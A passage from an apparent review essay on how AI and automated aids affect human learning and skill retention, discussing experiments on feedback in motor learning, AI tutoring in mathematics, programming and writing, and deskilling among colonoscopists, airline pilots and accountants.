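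The explanation based on missing and forgotten rules came after the results, which weakens it. None of these studies is known to have tested which rules the clinicians knew before the alerts began, so anyone can call a rule "missing" if the improvement lasted and "forgotten" if it did not. A short quiz beforehand would make the explanation testable. If the explanation is right, clinicians who got a rule wrong on the quiz should keep most of their improvement after the alerts end, and those who got it right should lose most of theirs.

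### Dependence on constant feedback

Another explanation, the guidance hypothesis, comes from research on how people learn movements. Feedback after every attempt leads learners to the right movement, but they may come to depend on the feedback and pay too little attention to their own sense of whether the movement went well. They then do worse when the feedback stops.

In the best-known study, from 1990, Carolee Winstein and Richard Schmidt had people practise a patterned arm movement with a lever. Some saw their error after every attempt, while others saw it after about half of their attempts, and less often as practice went on. The two groups performed about equally well during practice. A day later, in a test without feedback, the group that had received less feedback was more accurate.

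Later work has made it less certain that reducing feedback improves learning. In 1998 Gabriele Wulf and colleagues taught people to make slalom movements on a ski simulator, a more complex skill than moving a lever, and found that they learned better with frequent feedback. This may be because beginners at a complex task still have too much to work out to benefit from less help. In 2022 Brad McKay and colleagues combined the results of experiments on reduced feedback and found too little good evidence to be confident that it improves learning.

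The hypothesis may still apply to critics. Even a critic that appears only when it detects a mistake in practice gives feedback on every order, because a doctor who sees no alert can take this as approval. Doctors could come to rely on the absence of alerts instead of checking for themselves, much as Bainbridge's argument would predict.

However, dependence on feedback cannot explain why the urine result lasted and the PSA result did not. The same clinicians received both alerts from the same system, each time they placed a relevant order. The difference must have come from the two rules, the patients, or how the researchers measured the results.

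### Fading and delaying help

If constant help creates dependence, a critic could reduce its help as the person improves, which teachers call fading. According to HealthDay, Petito and colleagues advise health systems either to leave such alerts on or to show them less often, though to keep clinicians from tiring of them rather than to prevent dependence. But withholding an alert for the sake of learning may let a mistake reach a patient, so fading suits alerts about unnecessary blood tests better than alerts about dangerous prescriptions.

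Delaying the comment is less risky, as long as it still arrives before anyone acts on the decision. A critic could first prompt the doctor to recheck the order, then show its objection. Ates's reflective condition worked this way and led to better new arguments than immediate comments did. This kind of delay is more useful in a clinic than the delays of hours or days that sometimes help in laboratory studies.

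A more precise approach is to give less help where a person stands to learn most. *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang et al., 2026) presents a program that does this for driving. The program shares control of the car with the learner instead of giving critiques or advice, but it addresses the same conflict between good performance now and skill later.

In ordinary shared control, the car follows a mixture of the learner's steering and an expert's. The expert's share is $\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.8$ the expert contributes 80%. Drivers who get this much help may do well without knowing which of their own inputs were wrong.

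Proximal State Nudging first estimates how much can be learned in each situation $s$, such as entering a particular bend at a particular speed:

$$\varphi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{with help}}(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{alone}}(s)\right]$$

Here $R$ is a score for how well the rest of the drive goes. If the learner would do equally well with or without help, the situation is either too easy or too hard, and $\varphi$ is low. A large difference means that the learner can manage with help but not yet alone. The program rescales $\varphi$ to lie between 0 and 1 and reduces the expert's share to $\alpha(1-\varphi)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, for example, the share is 0.6 where $\varphi$ is 0.25 and 0.2 where $\varphi$ is 0.75. The program also compares several paths and chooses the one with the best combination of driving score and average $\varphi$. A driver who always takes the ideal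 line through a bend never practises recovering from a bad one, so the program may guide the car onto a less comfortable path.

After tests with simulated learners, the researchers tried Proximal State Nudging on 60 people, mostly university students, in a driving simulator. Thirty raced around a track and 30 practised parallel parking. In each task, ten people used the method, ten used ordinary shared control and ten practised alone. Everyone drove without help before and after the practice.

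In racing, lap times improved about five times as much with Proximal State Nudging as with ordinary shared control. People who practised alone improved their lap times even more, but they ended up driving less smoothly and less like an expert than the Proximal State Nudging group, and had more than twice as many collisions during practice. In parking, Proximal State Nudging had its clearest advantage when people started from an angle they had not practised. The gain there was more than seven times that from ordinary shared control, which is some evidence of transfer. Ordinary shared control was still the safest way to practise parking.

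Ratios like "seven times" can exaggerate, because a small gain in the comparison group makes almost any other gain look large. With ten people per group and several measures of skill, some of the differences may also be due to chance. In these experiments, the program did not reduce its help as each person improved. The researchers estimated $\varphi$ beforehand from other novices and kept it fixed for the whole hour.

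The paper presents the method as a way to reduce skill atrophy, but the participants were learning a new task and had little skill to lose, so the experiment measured missed learning instead. The final test also came straight after practice, which was probably too early to show the full difference if the guidance hypothesis is right. Srivastava and colleagues name longer studies of retention as a next step.

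A medical critic could use the central idea, but it would need a measure of how well each doctor works alone. The sinusitis project suggests a way to get one, because its alert ran invisibly for a time and recorded what it would have flagged. A clinic could keep a critic silent for a random share of low-risk orders and count the mistakes it detects. If a doctor rarely made a particular mistake on those orders, the clinic could show that doctor comments about it less often, and restore them if the mistake returned.

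## What learners miss when the machine supplies the answer

A chatbot can keep a student from learning, much as too much steering help did with the novice drivers. To work out $(7/8 - 1/2) \times 5/6$ alone, a student has to see that the subtraction needs a common denominator, turn 1/2 into 4/8, multiply the resulting 3/8 by 5/6, and simplify 15/48 to 5/16. A student who copies 5/16 from a chatbot gets the mark but skips the steps that would have built the skill. Because the answer is right, nothing reveals the gap until the student has to solve a similar problem alone.

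### High marks in practice, low marks alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this, in which nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics with different kinds of support. One group used GPT Base, a chat program much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Teachers contributed to GPT Tutor's design, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's online magazine. The control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The practice covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, and students took a closed-book exam in the same 90-minute session as the practice.

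| Group | Practice score compared with control | Exam score compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

Hints prevented most of the harm. But students who got hints did more than twice as well as the control group in practice and no better in the exam, so the hints did not teach them more than the textbook did. Students also misjudged their own learning. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, those with GPT Base felt they had learned as much as their peers, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than they had.

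*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) found a similar mismatch. People with an AI assistant did better while they had it but had no reliable advantage in later rounds without it. Among the 97 who used the standard assistant, those who scored higher with it tended to score lower alone (correlation −0.31). Yet assisted participants rated their success in the unassisted work higher than people who had never had the assistant did.

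Experienced people can miss learning too, if the task is new to them. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly, most of whom had been coding for at least four years. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The researchers gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio and told them to work as fast as they could. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the concepts they had just used.

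The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the control group about 67%. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17%, although the 4.15 points they report on a 27-point quiz come to about 15 percentage points. The AI group scored about a quarter lower than the control group, a larger relative loss than the 17% in Turkey. The AI group was also not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. These programmers also reported learning more than the AI group did, so people do sometimes notice the difference.

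### Missed practice or less effort

Both experiments tested people right after practice, when a low score can reflect frustration as well as missed learning. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) looked at effort more directly through three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension, with 1,222 people in total. In the fraction experiments, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed it without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

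| Results on the last three problems | Had used AI | Never had AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: solved | 57% | 74% |
| Experiment 1: skipped | 20% | 11% |
| Experiment 2: solved | 71% | 77% |
| Experiment 2: skipped | 10% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with AI could pass this test without knowing any fractions. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In Experiment 2, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest, and the gap in problems solved fell from 17 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not.

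Liu and colleagues report the same general pattern for reading and conclude that AI reduces persistence as well as performance. The evidence on persistence is weaker in Experiment 2. Skipping would explain only about half of the 6-point gap, even if AI users would have solved every extra problem they skipped.

It is not clear what explains the rest. Adults do not forget how to add fractions in ten minutes, so this was not deskilling. The control group had the advantage of having just practised on 11 problems, but the AI group also had to adjust to losing a tool without notice. Riva and colleagues make a similar point about motivation. A delayed test would help separate these explanations, because the effects of missed learning should remain after annoyance at losing a chatbot has faded. In a chess-club experiment described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning?*,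 learners who could request help were still behind weeks later, which is some evidence of a lasting effect.

### What people do with the help

Many people in these experiments used the AI for something other than answers. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the programmers and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
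|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

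The people in the last row used the AI most like a critic and had the lowest scores. They relied on it to solve their problems without asking about the reasons, so they missed the debugging practice that the control group got. But the row contains only four people, who chose to work this way, and programmers who were struggling probably asked for more help with errors. The 86% in the top row is no more reliable, since it comes from two people.

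Liu and colleagues' second experiment shows how misleading such comparisons can be. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% of those who had used it for hints or clarification. But people who had the AI and said they never used it solved 89%, while the control group solved 77%. Having an AI and not using it does not teach anyone fractions, so most of that 12-point lead presumably reflects the kind of people who chose not to use it. The hint users' lead over the answer users may also reflect the kind of people who asked for hints. The groups had scored about equally on the pretest, but it contained only three easy problems and could easily have missed differences in ability.

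In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied the penalty for asking for help. Their 124 participants solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked without help in the first and last phases. During the 20-minute middle phase, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal the correct position of one randomly chosen object. They earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point for each request. The researchers measured skill as the number of correctly placed objects per minute.

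| Middle phase | Average requests | Gain in correct objects per minute, first to last phase | Time per puzzle in last phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | 1.95 | 92 s |
| Expensive help | 3.3 | 1.66 | 87 s |
| Cheap help | 6.7 | 1.32 | 112 s |

The gains are in the order one would expect if help displaces learning, but the evidence is weak. The difference between cheap help and no AI is significant only on a lenient one-sided test with a threshold of 0.10. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.2. The price also had an uncertain effect on how often people asked for help, and 33 of the 82 people with access never asked. All three groups were about equally accurate in the last phase. The clearest difference is that people who had been given cheap help took longer, though time was one of several measures.

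For each puzzle, Wu and colleagues calculated the share of time a person worked before asking for help. Someone who worked alone for 90 seconds of a two-minute puzzle had a share of 75%. Higher shares correlated with greater improvement, even after the statistical model accounted for starting ability. Once the model also accounted for this share, the number of help requests had no detectable relationship with improvement.

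This agrees with the idea that people learn by reasoning before they get help. But nobody assigned participants to work alone for longer, and those who did may have been more patient or more interested in puzzles. An earlier puzzle study by Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026) found that heavy AI users fell behind comparable people while light users did not. It has the same limitation, because people matched on what researchers can measure may still differ in motivation.

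### Thirty months of homework

None of these experiments can show what happens when students use AI as they like for years. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) examines 30 months of records from 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county. By June 2025, about 80% of the students said they used generative AI. The records include scores on homework and monthly closed-book exams, and the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

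The researchers compared the change in students' results after they started using AI with the change over the same period among students who never used it. If one student's score fell from 100 to 80 while similar non-users stayed at 100, the estimated effect would be −20.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of starting to use AI |
|---|---|
| Homework scores after 6–10 months | +18% |
| Time per homework assignment after 6–10 months | 19 minutes less, from about 64 |
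| Monthly exams after 6–10 months | −20% |
| High-school entrance exam after two years or more | −24% |
| College entrance exam after two years or more | −18% |

These estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without AI, the scores of users and non-users would have changed in the same way. The two groups had nearly identical scores and trends before the users started, which supports the assumption, but something else may have happened to students at about the time they took up AI. In the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital*, Gabriel Demombynes gives the example of a child whose parents migrate for work, and who might then both turn to AI and do worse at school. Strömberg and colleagues reply that a fall of 20% within six months was extremely rare among students not using AI. Demombynes accepts that other shocks probably played only a minor role.

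The dates are a more serious concern, because students were recalling in June 2025 when they had first used AI, sometimes years earlier. Strömberg and colleagues estimate a fall of about 25% by early 2023 among students who said they had started in the autumn of 2022. But ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and Doubao, one of the most popular tools in the county, in August 2023. The researchers argue that dates that are too early would only make the harm appear to build up more slowly, but that does not explain a large fall before students had a capable chatbot. Few students reported starting this early, so the estimates for monthly exams do not depend on them. The large losses on entrance exams do depend on early starters, because a student with two years of use by June 2025 must have started by June 2023. Across all users, the average loss on those exams was only 7%, and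 the records contain too few entrance exams per student to check earlier trends.

The monthly losses are also very large, at 1.4 standard deviations. Demombynes notes that an AI tutoring programme in Nigeria produced a gain of 0.31. Part of the contrast comes from the measure, because averages across many subjects vary less than marks in one subject. In mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84. The study is good evidence that unsupervised use of AI for homework reduces learning, but its figures may well be too high.

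Strömberg and colleagues think most of the harm comes from students who have AI do their homework. After more than five months of use, 81% of AI users finished assignments in under 50 minutes, faster than almost any non-user, and typically got high homework marks and low exam marks. Those who took 50 to 65 minutes did about as well in exams as non-users who took equally long. *The 50 Percent Problem*, in the newsletter buildcognitiveresonance, objects that comparing students with equal homework times removes the main finding, because AI is what made most students spend less time. The lost homework time came to only 5–6% of weekly study time, which seems too little to explain a 20% fall in exam scores on its own. Students who copied their weekend homework may have copied other work too, or followed later lessons less well because they had missed the practice.

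### Learning more with less effort

Other experiments have found that AI help improves later unaided work. Many meta-analyses also report that AI improves learning, but the National Education Policy Center describes a review of almost 70 of them that raised serious doubts about their quality. Individual experiments with unaided tests are therefore a better guide.

*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people rewrote cover letters. All participants first had a short lesson on five principles of clear writing, such as using fewer words and making a text easy to navigate. Some then practised rewriting a poor letter with an AI tool that instantly revised it according to those principles. Others practised alone, did no practice or, in a later experiment, only looked at a letter the AI had revised. Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without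 AI, and some took another test a day later.

| Comparison | Lead in standard deviations, first test | Lead one day later |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with AI over practice alone (2,238 people in the experiment) | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Practice with AI over no practice (same experiment) | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Practice with AI over practice alone (2,003 people in the experiment) | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Seeing one AI-revised letter over practice alone (same experiment) | 0.37 | 0.32 |
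| Practice with AI over feedback from human editors (2,997 people in the experiment) | 0.20 | Not tested |

In the first experiment, people who practised with AI made about a quarter as many keystrokes as those who practised alone, but they learned more, and the benefit was just as large the next day. Looking at one revised letter was as useful as practising with the tool and took even less effort.

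The comparison with human editors is the closest to critiquing, because participants wrote their own letter first and revised it the next day with help. The editors had an average of 25 years' experience and supplied comments and a rewritten letter. The AI supplied only a rewritten letter, yet people who used it scored higher on the new letter. But GPT-4o scored the letters on the same five principles that the AI tool applied, which may have favoured people who had seen the tool's work. When human raters compared pairs of letters and chose which applicant they would rather interview, the AI and editor groups did equally well. In the other two experiments, human raters favoured people who had practised with AI over those who had practised alone, but only by about four percentage points.

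*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which found the lasting gain in undergraduates' test scores mentioned earlier, also examined their writing. The students used ordinary generative AI to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay on it. Their essays were hardly better than other students' while they had the AI, but the essays they wrote alone a week later were better in style and relevance. This delayed gain was larger among students who had used the AI to explain concepts than among those who had it write for them. However, the students chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

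Karny, Mayer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with AI Assistance*, detected neither harm nor benefit to learning. Their 189 participants played a game in which they steered a square to catch moving targets worth different amounts. An AI planned up to three catches ahead and showed where to click next. Players had its help for the first eight minutes, the last eight, all 16, or not at all. Scores were generally better while the AI was on, but players who lost it halfway did not do detectably better or worse in the second half than players who never had it. With fewer than 50 people per group and only 16 minutes of play, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

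### Why some answers teach

The disagreement may arise partly because some answers show more than others about how they were reached. A reader who has just learned the five principles can see them in a good cover letter's short sentences and clear layout, but the answer 5/16 shows nothing about common denominators. Lira and colleagues doubt that their results would extend to mathematics or programming, where the final answer often does not show how to reach it.

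A worked example, which shows each step of a solution, can fill this gap. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised mathematics with worked solutions from ChatGPT, with help written by human tutors, or with no help. The ChatGPT group improved by 17% and the group without help by 1.85%. The gains of the ChatGPT and human tutor groups did not differ significantly. Mathematics students can therefore learn from a machine that supplies the answer, at least when it also shows the method.

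But seeing the method is not always enough to learn it. Shen and Tamkin's programmers could read every line of code the AI wrote, and those who simply pasted it in learned little. They were working against the clock and could finish without understanding the code. People in the meal experiments could likewise accept a recommended answer without using the explanation beside it. The people who only saw a revised letter had less reason to skip over it, because they had no other task at that point.

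How much people miss by using AI also depends on how much they would have learned by practising without it. People who practised cover letters alone did no better a day later than people who had not practised at all, so those who used AI missed very little by doing less of the work. Solo practice taught people much more in the puzzle experiment, where the correct solution appeared after each puzzle. People who never used AI placed 90% more objects correctly per minute by the end. The programmers without AI also got useful feedback whenever their code failed.

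Design probably matters too. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a benefit from AI that teachers designed for learning. But teacher involvement does not guarantee a gain, since the hint-giving tutor in Turkey also had teacher input and did not improve exam scores.

### Time alone before the AI

If learners lose out by skipping their own reasoning, an obvious remedy is to withhold the AI until they have tried alone. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a version of this with 334 university students, who had 25 minutes to study an economics textbook and then took a test without the book or any AI. One group had an AI tutor for the whole study period, another got the tutor only after reading alone for 10 minutes, and a third had only the book.

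The researchers expected the delay to help, but students with the tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than those with only the book, while students who had to wait scored 0.13 higher, which was not a significant gain. The difference between the two AI groups was uncertain (p = 0.066), so the experiment does not support waiting, but it does not establish that waiting is harmful.

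The students who had the tutor from the start used it gradually, asking more as they read. Those who had to wait sent a burst of longer questions as soon as it became available. Fischer and colleagues think this disrupted their learning. A simpler explanation is that the students who waited had only 15 minutes with a useful tutor, while the other group had 25. Separating the two explanations would require another group that had the tutor for only the first 15 minutes.

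The students also had no problem to solve during those first 10 minutes. They read a text and could not take notes, so they had no answer of their own to compare with what the tutor told them. Reading first is therefore quite different from drafting a plan before a critic reviews it. The tutor couldn't do the students' work for them either, because they would answer the test questions alone. Lira and colleagues cite research in which people learned more when they attempted a task alone before using AI than when they used AI first. Their own experiment with human editors can't test this, because everyone in it wrote a draft before getting help.

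## Skill loss among experienced practitioners

Experienced doctors, pilots and accountants have much more skill to lose than the students and volunteers in these experiments. Some have worked with machines long enough for researchers to ask whether their skills have declined. Much of the recent argument is about a study of colonoscopy in Poland.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

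*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the centres installed software that marks suspected polyps on the live video. This software was a concurrent aid, whereas a critic would have pointed out what the doctor had missed only after they finished inspecting a stretch of bowel.

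After the installation, the software was on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before the installation with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software.

Before AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination, which are more dangerous, stayed the same, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Those numbers are too small to be very reassuring.

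The centres differed a lot. Subtracting the published figures for the first period from the totals gives the rates for the second:

| Centre | Before AI | After AI, software off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers slipped the most. She may be right, but Budzyń and colleagues point out that regression to the mean could produce the same pattern. A centre that scores 39.7% over three months has probably had some luck as well as skill, so its next score will tend to be lower regardless of the software it uses. The figures for groups of doctors have the same problem. Scores for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5%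 to 22.4%, while those for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change that could easily be chance.

### Objections to the study

The study's main weakness is its before-and-after design. No group of endoscopists went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the study's first period to 1,382 in its second. Patients from a waiting list may differ from earlier patients in ways the records do not capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients, so the researchers could not fully adjust for it.

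Budzyń and colleagues reply that the second group contained more men and more patients under sedation, which should have raised the detection rate. But the patients were also slightly younger, and age mattered far more than sex in the study's analysis. The adjustment only divided patients into two age groups, split at 60, so it could have missed age differences within each group. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also objects that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. If doctors were hurrying because they had more patients to examine, their detection rates would have fallen without any loss of skill.

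The researchers chose a short window because experienced doctors' skills were unlikely to drift much in a few months for unrelated reasons. But the two three-month periods fall in different seasons, and three months cannot show whether a decline continues, levels off or reverses.

The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the 734 examinations they did with AI, compared with 22.4% on days without AI and 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI may look more useful in randomised trials than it is, because doctors in the comparison group have already become worse at working alone. That is possible, but the results would look much the same if the later patients had fewer adenomas to find and the software helped a little.

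Even if the fall was real, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Someone who has searched for polyps for decades is unlikely to forget what they look like in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the software was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was marking polyps. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the marks may search less actively when the software is off. The difference doesn't help the patient, but a lapse of attention should be much quicker to reverse than a lost ability.

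In a letter responding to the study and sharing its title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors who hand over one task to AI may use their attention better elsewhere, such as in exposing more of the bowel wall. They still want hospitals to schedule regular practice with the AI off and to track performance separately with and without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori are more cautious in their published reply than in the original paper. They describe the study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to establish whether the effect is genuine.

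### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

One such trial was published in June 2026 by a group that included Yuichi Mori, who also co-wrote the Polish study. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

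| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI than before having it. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three declined. This is the best evidence against lasting deskilling, because the doctors were measured both before they had the AI and after they lost it, but it does not rule out a moderate loss. The confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish decline.

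The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with the AI than without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been reluctant to use it. People who pay little attention to an aid are unlikely to come to depend on it, so this was a fairly weak test of whether using AI erodes skill.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they did their unaided examinations, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks might fade once they are gone for good. The Polish rate also includes adenomas of any size, so it would fall if doctors became less careful about very small growths, a change the Norwegian measure would not detect.

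*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese hospital for three years after it put AI detection software in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations before the software arrived. The difference in timing does not explain this result, because these doctors also alternated between working with and without AI. But doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, so ordinary learning could hide a modest harm from the AI.

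*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the Japanese study, finds the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the software. Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, were more worried by the cancer findings. Doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients in the rooms without AI but only 0.7% in the rooms with it. Henry and East suggest that the software's marks may draw attention to trivial growths and away from serious ones. Okumura answers in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for the software to matter much, so the patients in the two sets of rooms probably differed. This defence is plausible, but it weakens the study, because patients who differed in their cancers may also have differed in their adenomas.

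Together, the colonoscopy studies suggest that a permanent loss of skill is unlikely over the periods tested. Doctors' unaided performance may still drop temporarily while they are using AI on other days, but only the Polish study found such a drop.

The less experienced Norwegians are a separate case because they were still learning. Their detection rate was 4.4 points higher after using the AI than before, but almost all of that gain disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average even if no one improved. Okumura's reply cites a retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues that reported better later colonoscopies among trainees who had started with detection software. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (2025), on AI-supported training for radiology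 residents, also concerns people who are still learning. Such research can show that trainees gained skill, provided they end by reading new images without the AI, but not what happens to specialists who learned to read images years before the AI arrived. The research on residents is relevant to machine critiquing only if they commit to a reading before they see the machine's.

### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

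Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have. The autopilot and its companion systems fly the aircraft, a flight management computer tracks its position and steers it along the planned route, and a warning system detects instrument failures. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator without these systems. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying.

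The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, which shows a pilot which way to steer, turned off. When the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course on one of 48 assignments. They strayed from the assigned speed on 15% of assignments and from the assigned altitude on 10%, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. None of these differences was statistically significant, though with so few pilots the study could have missed a moderate one.

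The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight and working out what was wrong. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight management computer, and later disabled the warning system and introduced faults into the instruments.

| Error | Pilots who made it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Did not set the final approach course printed on the chart | 4 |
| Misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 |
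| Descended below the minimum altitude | 3 |
| Did not fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 |
| Followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet off the assigned altitude | 12 |
| Followed false airspeed readings until the stall warning went off | 15 |

Only one of the 16 pilots completed the navigation exercise without an error. The errors came from failing to look at the chart at the right time, work out where they were and decide what came next, which the computer normally does for them. They had not forgotten how to use the equipment, since 15 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 reached it.

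The altimeter fault is the most relevant to critics, because the missing system checks for errors. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not compare their altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and all five then left their assigned altitude. People who rely on a critic to catch mistakes might also notice that something looks odd but not investigate. The analogy is loose, though, because the warning system checks instruments and a critic checks the person's own work.

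The study has no earlier scores for these pilots, so it cannot prove that they were once better. All 16 recalled considerable training in navigating by beacon, and none had practised it recently, which makes a loss likely. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills survived, but their memory for procedures and related mental skills had deteriorated significantly. This fits Bainbridge's view that mental skills need regular use, but gives less support to her fear that manual skills would also decay.

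Casner and colleagues had hoped that pilots might keep their mental skills by following what the computer was doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Attentive monitoring may have preserved the other pilots' skills, or inattentive people may navigate worse on the day, and the experiment can't show which explanation is right. Pilots who said they practised handling puzzling instrument readings did no better with the faults, perhaps because airline training covers only a few familiar ones.

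### The accountants who could not do without their software

In *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) describe a more complete loss of skill at an accounting firm in Northern Europe with nearly 1,000 employees. From 2008 its accountants used a program that managed clients' fixed assets, such as machinery and buildings. In 2015 the firm dropped the program to simplify its computer systems, and its staff found that they could no longer do the work without it.

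The work is difficult because accounts and tax returns often follow different rules. Suppose a client buys a machine for €100,000. The accounts might spread the cost evenly over ten years, at €10,000 a year, while the tax rules allow a deduction of 25% of the remaining value each year. The tax deduction is then €25,000 in the first year and €18,750 in the second, so after two years the total difference is €23,750. An accountant has to record that difference every year for every asset. Otherwise, the error grows and becomes difficult to trace.

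The old program had recorded the differences automatically. Some months after its removal, clients and the tax agency began to ask why the balance sheets did not add up. No one had entered the differences, because the accountants had not known they needed to. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old program's supplier to find the errors.

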